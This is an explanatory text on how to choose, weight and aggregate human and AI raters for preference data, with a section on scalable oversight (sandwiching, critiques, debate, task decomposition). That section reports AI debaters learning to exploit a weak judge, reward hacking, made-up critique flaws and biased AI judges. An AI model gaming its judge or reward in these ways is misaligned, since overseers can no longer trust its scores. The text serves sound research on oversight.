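Without a score sheet, raters weigh voice quality and pronunciation errors differently. In the survey, 56% preferred a voice of excellent quality that mispronounced two words, while 33% preferred a more artificial one that made no mistakes. The score sheet applies the same weights to everyone's ratings, which gives a lot of power to whoever sets the deductions. Varadhan and colleagues developed their deductions with raters over several months and suggest that they should depend on the use. An audiobook publisher, for example, might give more weight to liveliness and rhythm.

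With score sheets, the standard deviation of the grades fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. The researchers take this as a sign that raters were less unsure what to grade. That is probably part of the reason, but the sheet also narrows the range of scores. Its guidelines suggest 70 for a monotonous voice and 60 for one that is much too fast or slow, so even a robotic, badly paced voice starts at about 65 before deductions. In Tamil, the badly damaged anchor's score rose from 20 to 45. In English, where the researchers tried only the version with both changes, the spread did not shrink significantly. The sheet also took nearly twice as long to complete.

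A rubric applies the same idea to text. It is a list of criteria for a particular question, each worth a number of points. For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist might write:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 180 milligrams | +10 |
| Explains how to measure the syrup | +3 |
| Says when to call a doctor | +3 |
| Gives a dose above 180 milligrams | −10 |

The friendly answer with 360 milligrams scores 3 + 3 − 10, or −4, while the curt answer with the right dose scores 10. A rater who knows nothing about medicine can calculate these scores because the pharmacist's knowledge is already in the criteria. The pharmacist's vote would have little effect in a large pool of untrained raters, but those raters can use one rubric to score every answer to the question.

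HealthBench tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics written by physicians. According to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower and their handling of emergencies was still unreliable. A total score can hide such failures because points for a clear explanation can offset a missed warning.

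Developers can also use rubric scores as the reward in training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites work on this, including *Rubrics as Rewards*, which covers tasks whose answers a program can't verify. It also cites research on whether language models can write reliable rubrics. Model-written rubrics would cost far less than a pharmacist's, but they won't check for errors the model can't identify.

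Human experts can also leave important criteria out of a rubric. Suppose a third answer gives 180 milligrams, explains the syrup, says when to call a doctor, and tells the parent to repeat the dose every two hours. It earns all 16 points, although parents should normally wait at least four hours between doses. The pharmacist who wrote the rubric knows this but didn't think to include it. A pharmacist reading the answer would probably have noticed the error, so some expertise can be lost when experts write criteria instead of judging answers. The omission is more serious when the rubric is used for training, because the model gets no reward for getting unlisted items right.

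The wording of a criterion also affects how much the rater needs to know. Raters must rely on their own knowledge to apply "gives a safe dose". They don't need that knowledge to apply "gives the dose as 180 milligrams", but that criterion works only for this child. Rubrics also tend to miss qualities that are hard to itemize, such as whether an answer would calm a frightened parent. A developer can limit these problems by having experts regularly read high-scoring answers without the rubric and add a criterion for each new error they find.

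### What a listening test should report

Readers can judge a test's references, anchors and scales only if the researchers describe them. In October 2026, Modrzejewski and colleagues proposed a minimum protocol for listening tests of generated music. It asks researchers to:

1. explain how they chose the prompts and clips, and how many outputs each system produced per prompt
2. state how many listeners took part, how they recruited them, what musical training the listeners had and whether any were authors, with separate results for experts and lay listeners
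3. shuffle the clips for each listener and hide which system made them
4. have each listener judge several clips per system, and several listeners judge each clip
5. give an interval for the difference between systems, not just the spread of the grades
6. account for the fact that grades from one listener, or for one clip, tend to resemble each other
7. correct for making many comparisons, or say that they didn't
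8. describe the playback device, the loudness, and the length and sample rate of the clips
9. run a human test on the same clips if they trained the system against a learned judge, a program that predicts people's ratings

The LILAC test shows why the fifth item matters. LILAC averaged 51.4 and its closest competitor 48.5, but Yi and colleagues report that the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3.3 to +9.0 points. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that an interval like this doesn't show which system is better or that they are equal.

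The ninth item guards against a circular result, since a system can learn to score well with a learned judge without producing output that people like. Learned judges also have biases. The tutorial cites a 2026 finding that judges trained on one set of song ratings used genre as a proxy for quality and overrated pop.

The protocol covers listeners' musical training but not whether they could hear the errors. Researchers could follow all nine rules with a panel of trained pianists who never notice a garbled lyric. They could fill this gap by also reporting how well the listeners detected planted errors.

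## Choosing and weighting raters

Experts charge far more than untrained raters, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a few votes from experts and many from untrained raters. An expert such as a pharmacist can write a rubric for untrained raters to reuse, but someone still has to catch errors the rubric doesn't list.

### What a fixed budget buys

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

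mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of votes, variance is how much individual votes scatter, and bias is how far their average would be from the truth even with unlimited votes. Collecting more votes shrinks only the second term.

Suppose 80% of people who knew all the facts would choose answer Y over answer X, but only 60% of untrained raters do, because some of them miss an error in X. Expert votes cost $100 each and have no bias. The variance of a yes-or-no vote is p(1 − p), which for experts is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Untrained votes cost $2 each, with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of about 0.25.

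| Budget | Expert votes | Their error | Untrained votes | Their error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 0.160 | 50 | 0.045 |
| $300 | 3 | 0.053 | 150 | 0.042 |
| $400 | 4 | 0.040 | 200 | 0.041 |
| $2,000 | 20 | 0.008 | 1,000 | 0.040 |

The crowd has a smaller error than the experts below about $390, and a larger one above that. The crowd's error never falls below 0.04, the square of its bias.

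Experts can be the better choice even though hardly anyone spends $390 on one comparison, because a reward model learns from many comparisons at once. If 1,000 of them contain a wrong dose and untrained raters tend to miss wrong doses, the raters' random errors average out across the 1,000 but their bias remains. The relevant budget is then closer to what the developer spends on all the comparisons with that kind of error. At $2 each, that is $2,000, enough for 20 expert votes. But 20 comparisons would cover few of the situations in which doses come up, so the experts' real advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

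The break-even point depends heavily on the bias. Halving the bias to 0.1 raises the break-even point to $1,550, and doubling the bias to 0.4 makes a single expert vote better than any number of votes from untrained raters. A developer can estimate the bias for each kind of question by having experts judge a sample of the crowd's comparisons.

### Sending each comparison to the right rater

Routing means sending each comparison to raters who can see the errors it is likely to contain. It is used because the bias will be large for some questions and close to zero for others. A question about a child's medicine goes to a nurse or pharmacist, and a program that handles customer data goes to a programmer who will read the code, but a picture of a sunset can go to any rater.

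Suppose 50 out of 1,000 comparisons need an expert. Sending everything to experts costs $100,000, while routing costs $6,900.

The developer has to guess which errors are possible before anyone has found them. Raters can't do this reliably themselves, since a friendly answer with a wrong dose doesn't look hard to judge. Software can flag questions that mention medicines or contracts, but it should also check the answers, because a parent might ask how to get a feverish toddler to sleep and the chatbot might bring up paracetamol unprompted.

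Any such filter will miss some cases, so the developer should also have experts check a random sample of the comparisons it let through. The sample can't be tiny, because if experts find no missed errors in 20 comparisons, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

Raters now include language models. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that a selection method has to decide whether a person or a model should supply a label, and then which person or model. A model can also propose a label for a person to confirm or change. This saves time, but a rater who can't see the error will probably confirm a wrong label if it looks plausible.

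*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) studies how to divide a limited budget when some pairs are more ambiguous than others and some workers more reliable. A developer using this approach would stop paying for votes on a pair once the result was clear and spend the money on a harder one.

### How developers divide the work

Coyne examines two accounts of how large laboratories chose raters in 2022. OpenAI checked agreement and also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. Anthropic chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Both criteria favor thoughtful writers, who may lack specialist knowledge such as the safe dose of paracetamol for a toddler.

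Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, give a much more detailed account of a later project. The company Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets and used them to train reward models. The work went in rounds:

1. People checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves.
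2. Language models labelled more pairs, after seeing similar pairs that people had already checked.
3. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the people's.
4. For each pair the reward model got wrong, software fetched eight similar pairs for the next round. For a pair it got right with 90% confidence, the software fetched only one.

People helped label about a million pairs over eight rounds, with the effort going where the reward model was failing. The models then processed the rest without human help and kept 26 million pairs in all. Human labels defined what counted as a failure, so if the annotators all missed a kind of error, no round would have included a search for more examples of it.

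In one experiment, the same people checked three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help. The scores are averages over several tests of reward models:

| What people had when they checked the pairs | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools, under the full protocol | 74.2 |

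The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Tools and instructions can evidently make up for some missing knowledge. A parent who has to look up the dose will probably find 15 milligrams per kilogram, and using a parent this way costs less than hiring a pharmacist.

In a related experiment, human checking added 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone added only 0.1. The experiment used models from 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so the 0.1 figure is a poor guide to what models could add now.

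The team also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added the pairs back to the training data. This raised its best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that a lot of public preference data favors the wrong answer.

### How much one vote should count

After collecting the raters' votes, the developer has to combine them. A majority vote counts every rater equally, which wastes information if some raters are right more often than others.

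Suppose the developer knows how often each rater is right, and has no reason beforehand to favor answer A or answer B. A rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A. This vote is nine times as likely if A is really better than if B is, so by Bayes' rule the odds that A is better become 9 to 1. If the raters' mistakes are independent, each further vote multiplies the odds again. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each vote should have this weight:

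weight = log(p / (1 − p))

| How often the rater is right (p) | Odds from one vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

One rater who is right 90% of the time has about the same weight as eleven who are right 55% of the time. If the better rater picks A and ten of the weaker raters pick B, A is still slightly more likely to be right. If eleven pick B, the odds are about even.

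A developer still can't replace the expert with eleven such people, because they will rarely all agree. A majority vote of eleven is right only 63% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 160 people. At $2 each, they would cost $320, over three times as much as the expert.

### Estimating skill without known answers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were concerned with patient records, which can contain mistakes that nobody can check later.

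Their method alternates between two steps, according to Toloka's documentation for its software version. One step estimates the right answers from the votes and the raters' error rates, and the other estimates the error rates from those answers. The software can start by taking the majority vote on each item as the right answer.

Suppose Gwen matches the majority on 90% of the items she judges, while Hal and Ines each match it on 60%. On one item, only these three voted. Gwen picked A, and Hal and Ines picked B, so the majority vote is B. But Gwen's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, while the other two votes together give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, for B. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for A, so the software now estimates an 80% chance that A is right. This raises Gwen's score slightly and lowers the others'. The software keeps re-estimating the answers and rescoring the raters until the numbers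 stop changing.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. When raters judge whether a response contains an error, these rates are the hit rate and false-alarm rate used to calculate d′, but the software estimates them without planted errors.

### Reliability in the Bradley–Terry model

Preference data usually needs a score for each answer, not just a winner for each pair. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, estimates the answers' scores and the raters' quality together. It gives each rater a number η (eta) and mixes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability with its reverse:

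P(rater picks A) = η × P(A preferred to B) + (1 − η) × P(B preferred to A)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 guesses at random, and one with η near 0 usually picks the worse answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to giving every rater an η of 0.95.

Most later work uses a different number, β, which multiplies the gap between the scores:

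P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

| β | Picks the better answer, gap of 1 point | Gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 99.9% |

The standard model sets β to 1 for everyone. The log-odds of a correct vote are β times the gap, so on a pair with a gap of one point, β equals the weight from the earlier formula. In Crowd-BT, a rater with an η of 0.9 makes fewer mistakes as the gap grows, but still picks the worse answer at least 10% of the time. With β, even a rater with a low but positive value almost never makes a mistake if the gap is large enough.

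β describes how consistently a rater follows a ranking that everyone shares. This suits Olive's college students, who seemed to hear the same differences between loudspeakers as the trained panel but much less clearly. It doesn't suit raters who miss a wrong dose. Suppose the sound answer is really two points better, and untrained raters pick the flawed one 73% of the time because it is warmer. Lowering β can bring the predicted share down to 50% for each answer but no further. To fit these votes, the reward model has to score the flawed answer higher.

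*REALM* (2026) applies a similar idea to training language models directly on people's labels. It treats each label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, and learns the proportions from who supplied which label. This should work well for raters who are sometimes careless, but it cannot represent raters who all miss the same error, because they are not guessing at random.

### Five raters with a shared blind spot

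Suppose a nurse and five people who don't know children's doses judge the same 100 comparisons. Seventy require no medical knowledge, and each rater gets about 90% of those right. The other 30 depend on recognizing a wrong dose, and the nurse gets all of them right while the other five get all of them wrong.

The nurse is right on 93 comparisons and each of the others on 63. But Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority, which is wrong on all 30 dose comparisons:

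| | Really right | Matches the majority | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 93% | about 63% | 0.53 |
| Each of the other five | 63% | about 93% | 2.59 |

The method gets the scores backwards. On a dose comparison, the other five raters have a combined weight of 12.9 against the nurse's 0.53, so the software calculates odds of about 240,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because each new estimate of the answers confirms the scores that produced it. A plain majority vote would have made the same mistakes, but it would have recorded the nurse's dissent as one vote in six.

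Known answers can correct this, but adding a few to the others is not enough. If a pharmacist settles ten of the 30 dose comparisons and the developer enters those answers as fixed, the five still match 83 of the 100 answers, while the nurse matches only 73.

Even if the weights were based on the raters' true overall accuracy, the other five would narrowly outvote the nurse. At 93% accuracy, the nurse gets a weight of 2.59, while the others, at 63%, get 0.53 each, or 2.66 together. The weights assume that raters make mistakes independently, but these five always go wrong together, so on doses their five votes carry no more information than one. Overall accuracy also averages their judgments on doses, which are always wrong, with their judgments on everything else, which are fairly good.

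The developer should therefore measure each rater's skill on doses using only dose comparisons with known answers. On those, the nurse scores ten out of ten and the other five raters score zero. Applied literally, the formula would give those five raters negative weights and count their votes for A as evidence for B. It is safer to ignore their votes on doses, since their next mistake may be of a different kind, and to keep their votes on everything else.

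### Skill that varies by topic

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, built this variation into the Bradley–Terry model by letting β depend on the comparison as well as the rater. They tested this on two simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated raters gave the feedback, each skilled at judging a different part of the task.

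| How the system chose a rater | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| Most skilled for each comparison | 756 | 890 |

The scores are averages over five runs, and a perfect score is 1,000. The walking result is clear, but the balancing scores varied by more than 300 points between runs, so that improvement is less certain. The system was also given each rater's exact skill on each comparison, which, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman note, nobody knows for real people. The experiment therefore suggests roughly how much good routing could help, but doesn't show how to achieve it.

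Some comparisons fell outside every rater's specialty. The same problem could arise when raters compare chatbot answers about whether a parent can deduct the cost of a child's medical equipment from their taxes. A doctor could judge the medical part of each answer and an accountant the tax part, and a developer would do better to ask each of them about that part than to ask either for an overall preference.

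### Choosing whom to ask next

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a less reliable rater can often be more informative than the one with the highest β. A rater who never makes mistakes will pick A over B every time, whether A is slightly better or far better. If the rater makes occasional mistakes, they will sometimes pick B when the two are close, and how often they do so shows the size of the gap.

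Under the Bradley–Terry model, one vote gives β²p(1 − p) of information about the gap between outputs A and B, where β is the rater's reliability and p is the probability that the rater picks A. When the gap is three points, a vote from a rater with β = 1 is about seven times as informative as one from a rater with β = 2.2, because the more reliable rater's choice is nearly certain. When the gap is one point, the more reliable rater's vote is over twice as informative.

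The result holds only if raters make fewer mistakes as the gap between responses grows. A rater who can't recognize a wrong dose will miss it whether it is slightly too high or ten times too high, so we can't use that rater's mistakes to estimate how serious the error is. The result therefore doesn't justify hiring careless people to check doses.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for the price of each rater and lets the system decide when to ask one. In one simulation, a program recommended research papers to a student and could spend a day asking one of three professors, whose answers ranged from random to almost perfectly accurate. The program learned much more when it could choose the professor than when it was assigned one at random.

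Another simulation modeled a vaccine trial, with COVID-19 tests of different price and accuracy in place of raters. A program that never tested anyone scored slightly higher than one that chose which tests to use, probably because it spent nothing on testing, but it never learned which vaccine worked best. A developer who considers only the cost of labels could similarly save money but miss what the labels would have shown.

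Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose each comparison together with the rater who will judge it. They give each rater a separate β for each topic, and select the pairing that most reduces the overall uncertainty in the reward model. They prove that, with enough data, this method estimates rewards more precisely than methods that choose only the comparison or only the rater.

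The proof assumes the β values are known. In practice, the researchers suggest estimating them from past preferences, as they did with PRISM. But PRISM has no known answers, so a β estimated from it probably reflects how well a rater's choices fit the common pattern, and the nurse would again score badly on doses.

### Does weighting silence legitimate preferences?

Weighting by expertise can also give experts power over questions that aren't about facts. If a pharmacist has a weight of 2.2 and each parent a weight of 0.2 on every comparison, the pharmacist outvotes ten parents on whether an answer should sound warm.

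Software that learns raters' weights from their agreement with one another also gives less weight to people with unusual tastes. Someone who always prefers short answers will look unreliable in a pool that mostly prefers long ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation in labels from systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict. This distinction helps separate careless raters from the rest, but minority tastes and expert knowledge both produce systematic variation, so they can look identical in the votes alone.

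The standard reply is to collect judgments of correctness and taste separately and to give experts more weight only on correctness. A taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues can help separate the two. It sorts ten causes of disagreement into four classes: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. Only errors clearly justify giving experts more weight. When one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described the database and the other acted as the server, and a rater could reasonably prefer either. Disagreements over refusals often depend on values. In 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref, both answers were refusals and raters differed over which was better.

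Errors played a part in less than a quarter of the disagreements examined, so applying expert weights to every vote would mostly change the outcomes of disagreements that involved no errors. This would be true even if the real share were twice as high.

Forcing raters to agree about matters of taste can produce odd results. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recall a UCLA project that classified violence on television. The researchers focused on getting their raters to agree and succeeded, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll recommend resolving disagreement when a task has one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, and preserving it when raters have to draw on their own beliefs.

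Coyne goes further and assigns different questions to different people:

| Question | Whose judgment should count |
|---|---|
| Is the dose of a medicine correct? | People who know about doses |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | People who know or represent the community's standards |
| Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | A representative sample of the public |
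| Should its tone be excited or neutral? | The developer, perhaps after learning what customers like |

The last row reflects Coyne's argument that developers own their products and may choose the tone themselves rather than put it to a vote, much as a newspaper chooses its house style.

To use separate judgments in training, a developer could fit one model to the public's preferences and another to the experts' reports of errors, then combine them:

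reward = taste score − penalty × probability of a serious error

Suppose parents' votes put the friendly paracetamol answer one point ahead of the curt one, and the second model, trained on pharmacists' reports, gives a 95% chance that the friendly answer's dose is dangerous. If the penalty is five points multiplied by that probability, the friendly answer loses 4.75 points and ends up 3.75 behind, assuming the curt one has no error. A friendly answer with the right dose would keep its lead. In the pooled example, experts who supplied a tenth of the votes barely affected the score, whereas here a few reports from pharmacists are enough to reverse the ranking if the model learns from them to recognize wrong doses.

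Separate questions work less well if the same person answers both. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of overall quality. Those raters may care most about correctness, or they may assume that an answer they like is correct. Asking parents about tone and pharmacists about doses avoids the problem.

Separating the judgments also means that someone has to set the penalty for errors. With a penalty of five, a response that is certain to contain an error needs an advantage of at least five points in tone to make up for it, and pharmacists have no special authority over that trade-off. Coyne acknowledges that separating the judgments doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other, but points out that a single overall vote also weighs them, using weights that no one chose.

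Some judgments are hard to classify as matters of taste or expertise. Whether a joke demeans a group may look like a matter of taste to outsiders, while members of the group recognize an insult that others miss. Coyne notes that people in a particular position can often anticipate harms that outsiders can't. Weighting by expertise can give such people more influence than an equal vote would, if the developer tests for that ability instead of relying on job titles.

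## Overseeing models when few or no raters can see the errors

Weighting raters by skill helps only if some of them have the skill. A nurse can spot a wrong paracetamol dose, but if a model designs a new drug or writes a million lines of code, perhaps nobody available can tell whether the result is sound. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such work. Most proposed methods give an ordinary judge help, usually from another AI model. To test whether the help works, researchers need tasks that have known answers but that their judges can't do alone.

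### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practicing on tasks where a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, an approach Cotra called sandwiching. On medical questions, for example, a model might know more than a group of parents but less than a group of doctors. The parents try to get reliable advice from the model by any means except medical expertise. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add that the non-experts must not consult anything the experts have written. The doctors grade the result only at the end.

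The doctors' verdict plays the same role as the hidden reference in a listening test, and the test is worthless if the parents learn the verdict beforehand. But doctors can be wrong, while the hidden reference is certain to be undamaged. If the doctors and parents miss the same errors, the method will look successful even though those errors remain. Sandwiching also differs from a check on the judges because it tests a way of helping them, in the hope that this help will still work when no expert can grade the result.

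A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that this would go well, and compared it to a business owner who knows nothing about contracts hiring a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries, the commenter argued, and an owner who also knew contract law would still usually get a better contract. The warning is fair, but few owners can afford a second lawyer to challenge every clause of the first one's draft, whereas AI models make that kind of help cheap.

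### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version of the experiment, in which participants' only help was a conversation with an early chatbot. Some participants answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Others answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
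|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed a little over half the gap between participants and experts. Participants did well when they turned a question they couldn't answer into something they could check. Some asked the model for a quotation from the story and looked for it in the text. Others asked about each exam answer in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

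The participants also became more confident, sometimes too confident. When the group's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, its answer was wrong 19% of the time on the exam and 12% of the time on the stories. Some participants had accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and were hard to check.

The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts. They excluded the best of the five participants on each task, who scored 84% and 89% without help, because the design needs people who can't do the task alone. Engineers running a BS.1116 test would have kept those two and excluded the others. The exclusion also made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Current models are far stronger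 than the one in this experiment, so its results are more dated than its design.

### Model-written critiques

A critique is a model's list of faults in an output, which the judge reads alongside the output. For the friendly paracetamol answer, the list might include the fact that 12 kilograms times 15 milligrams per kilogram is 180 milligrams, not 360. A parent can check that multiplication without medical knowledge. But a critique could also contain a false claim, such as that 180 milligrams is too high.

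*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also made up some flaws. The 2022 study found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced outputs that were harder to criticize, so better critiques might do no more than offset the added difficulty of finding flaws.

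Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges instead of people. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model, acting as the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. A program had already checked every solution, so the researchers knew which verdicts were correct.

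They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 41%, because the judge recognized none of the wrong solutions.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
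| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance. Even the 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This helps training because each wrong solution a judge approves trains the model to produce more like it.

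The arguments after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, so a single critique is nearly as good as a full exchange and uses fewer resources.

The critique helped only when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the judge checked much less often once it had a critique to read, and tended to summarize the objection without testing it. These pairings also lacked a clearly better critic, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, a developer can measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking beforehand. If the critic does no better than the judge on problems with known answers, there is little reason to expect its critiques to help when the answers are unknown.

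### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks a side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that each debater would expose the other's mistakes. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a story, but in 2023 and 2024, debates did help when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. When the judge could see all the material, the gains were small or absent, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Those successes may not apply to raters who miss a wrong dose, because they can already see the whole answer.

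*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 human judges across five experiments. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, judges instead questioned a single model that argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true.

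| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| One person, debate, then a question about a related claim | 51% | 58% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path for human oversight, and the improvement in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. But random guessing would be right half the time, and a developer who trained on these verdicts would get the wrong label 42% of the time. Based on the percentages, about 90 people seem to have judged single debates in this way, which would make the 57.6% uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

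The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve, and the final difference between the groups is nine points, which could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues warn that consultancy looks artificially bad when the model has to defend answers it wouldn't endorse. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related claims, but the test for this gives p = 1.0, which provides no evidence for it.

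Among AI judges, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts got worse, but the drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss cases in groups. When all the judges in a group were alike, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In groups of different kinds of judge, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong. A developer who wants a discussion to bring out what the nurse knows should therefore choose the other participants carefully.

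Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Debate may need defenses against judges' blind spots, because a debater that finds one can win with a wrong answer.

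### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may be able to assess its pieces. For example, a parent may not know whether a paracetamol dose is right for their child, but they know the child's weight, can find the recommended milligrams per kilogram on a leaflet, and can multiply the two on a phone.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models that disagree work together to find the simpler points on which their disagreement depends, and the judge checks those points. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. This is easier for the judge than an ordinary debate, in which each side tries to persuade.

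Older proposals break a task into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, until a person can handle each piece. Small mistakes accumulate when the final verdict depends on all the pieces. A judge who is right about each of ten pieces 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

A list of parts, like a rubric, can leave something out, such as the interval between doses. If a model writes the list, it may leave out the point it got wrong, so an expert should check the list for at least a sample of tasks.

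### Testing AI judges of generated music

When an AI model replaces human raters, developers have to test its expertise as they would a person's. They usually report how well its ratings correlate with those of experts, but a correlation can't show what the model is responding to.

*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined five openly available models that can process sound. The models rated 2,748 clips from 31 music generators on musical quality and on how well each clip matched its prompt. Fourteen music experts had already rated the same clips.

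When the researchers removed the audio, the correlation between the models' scores and experts' quality ratings fell to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the models were using something in the sound. To find out what, the researchers kept each prompt but replaced its clip with one that another generator had made for the same prompt. If a model uses the audio, its scores should follow the experts' ratings of the new clips. All five models' scores did so for match with the prompt, but only two models' scores clearly did so for musical quality.

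The researchers also played pairs of clips in both orders, because a judge that picks the second clip both times is choosing by position rather than by the music.

| Judge | Correlation with experts on quality | Clearly follows the clip it hears, on quality | Picks the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | No | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | No | 69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | Yes | 78% |
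| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | No | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | Yes | 25% |

Among clips from a single generator, even the best of the five, Qwen3-Omni, gave quality scores that followed the experts' ratings of how well a clip matched its prompt much more than their ratings of quality. A developer who used it to train a music generator might get songs that follow prompts closely but sound no better.

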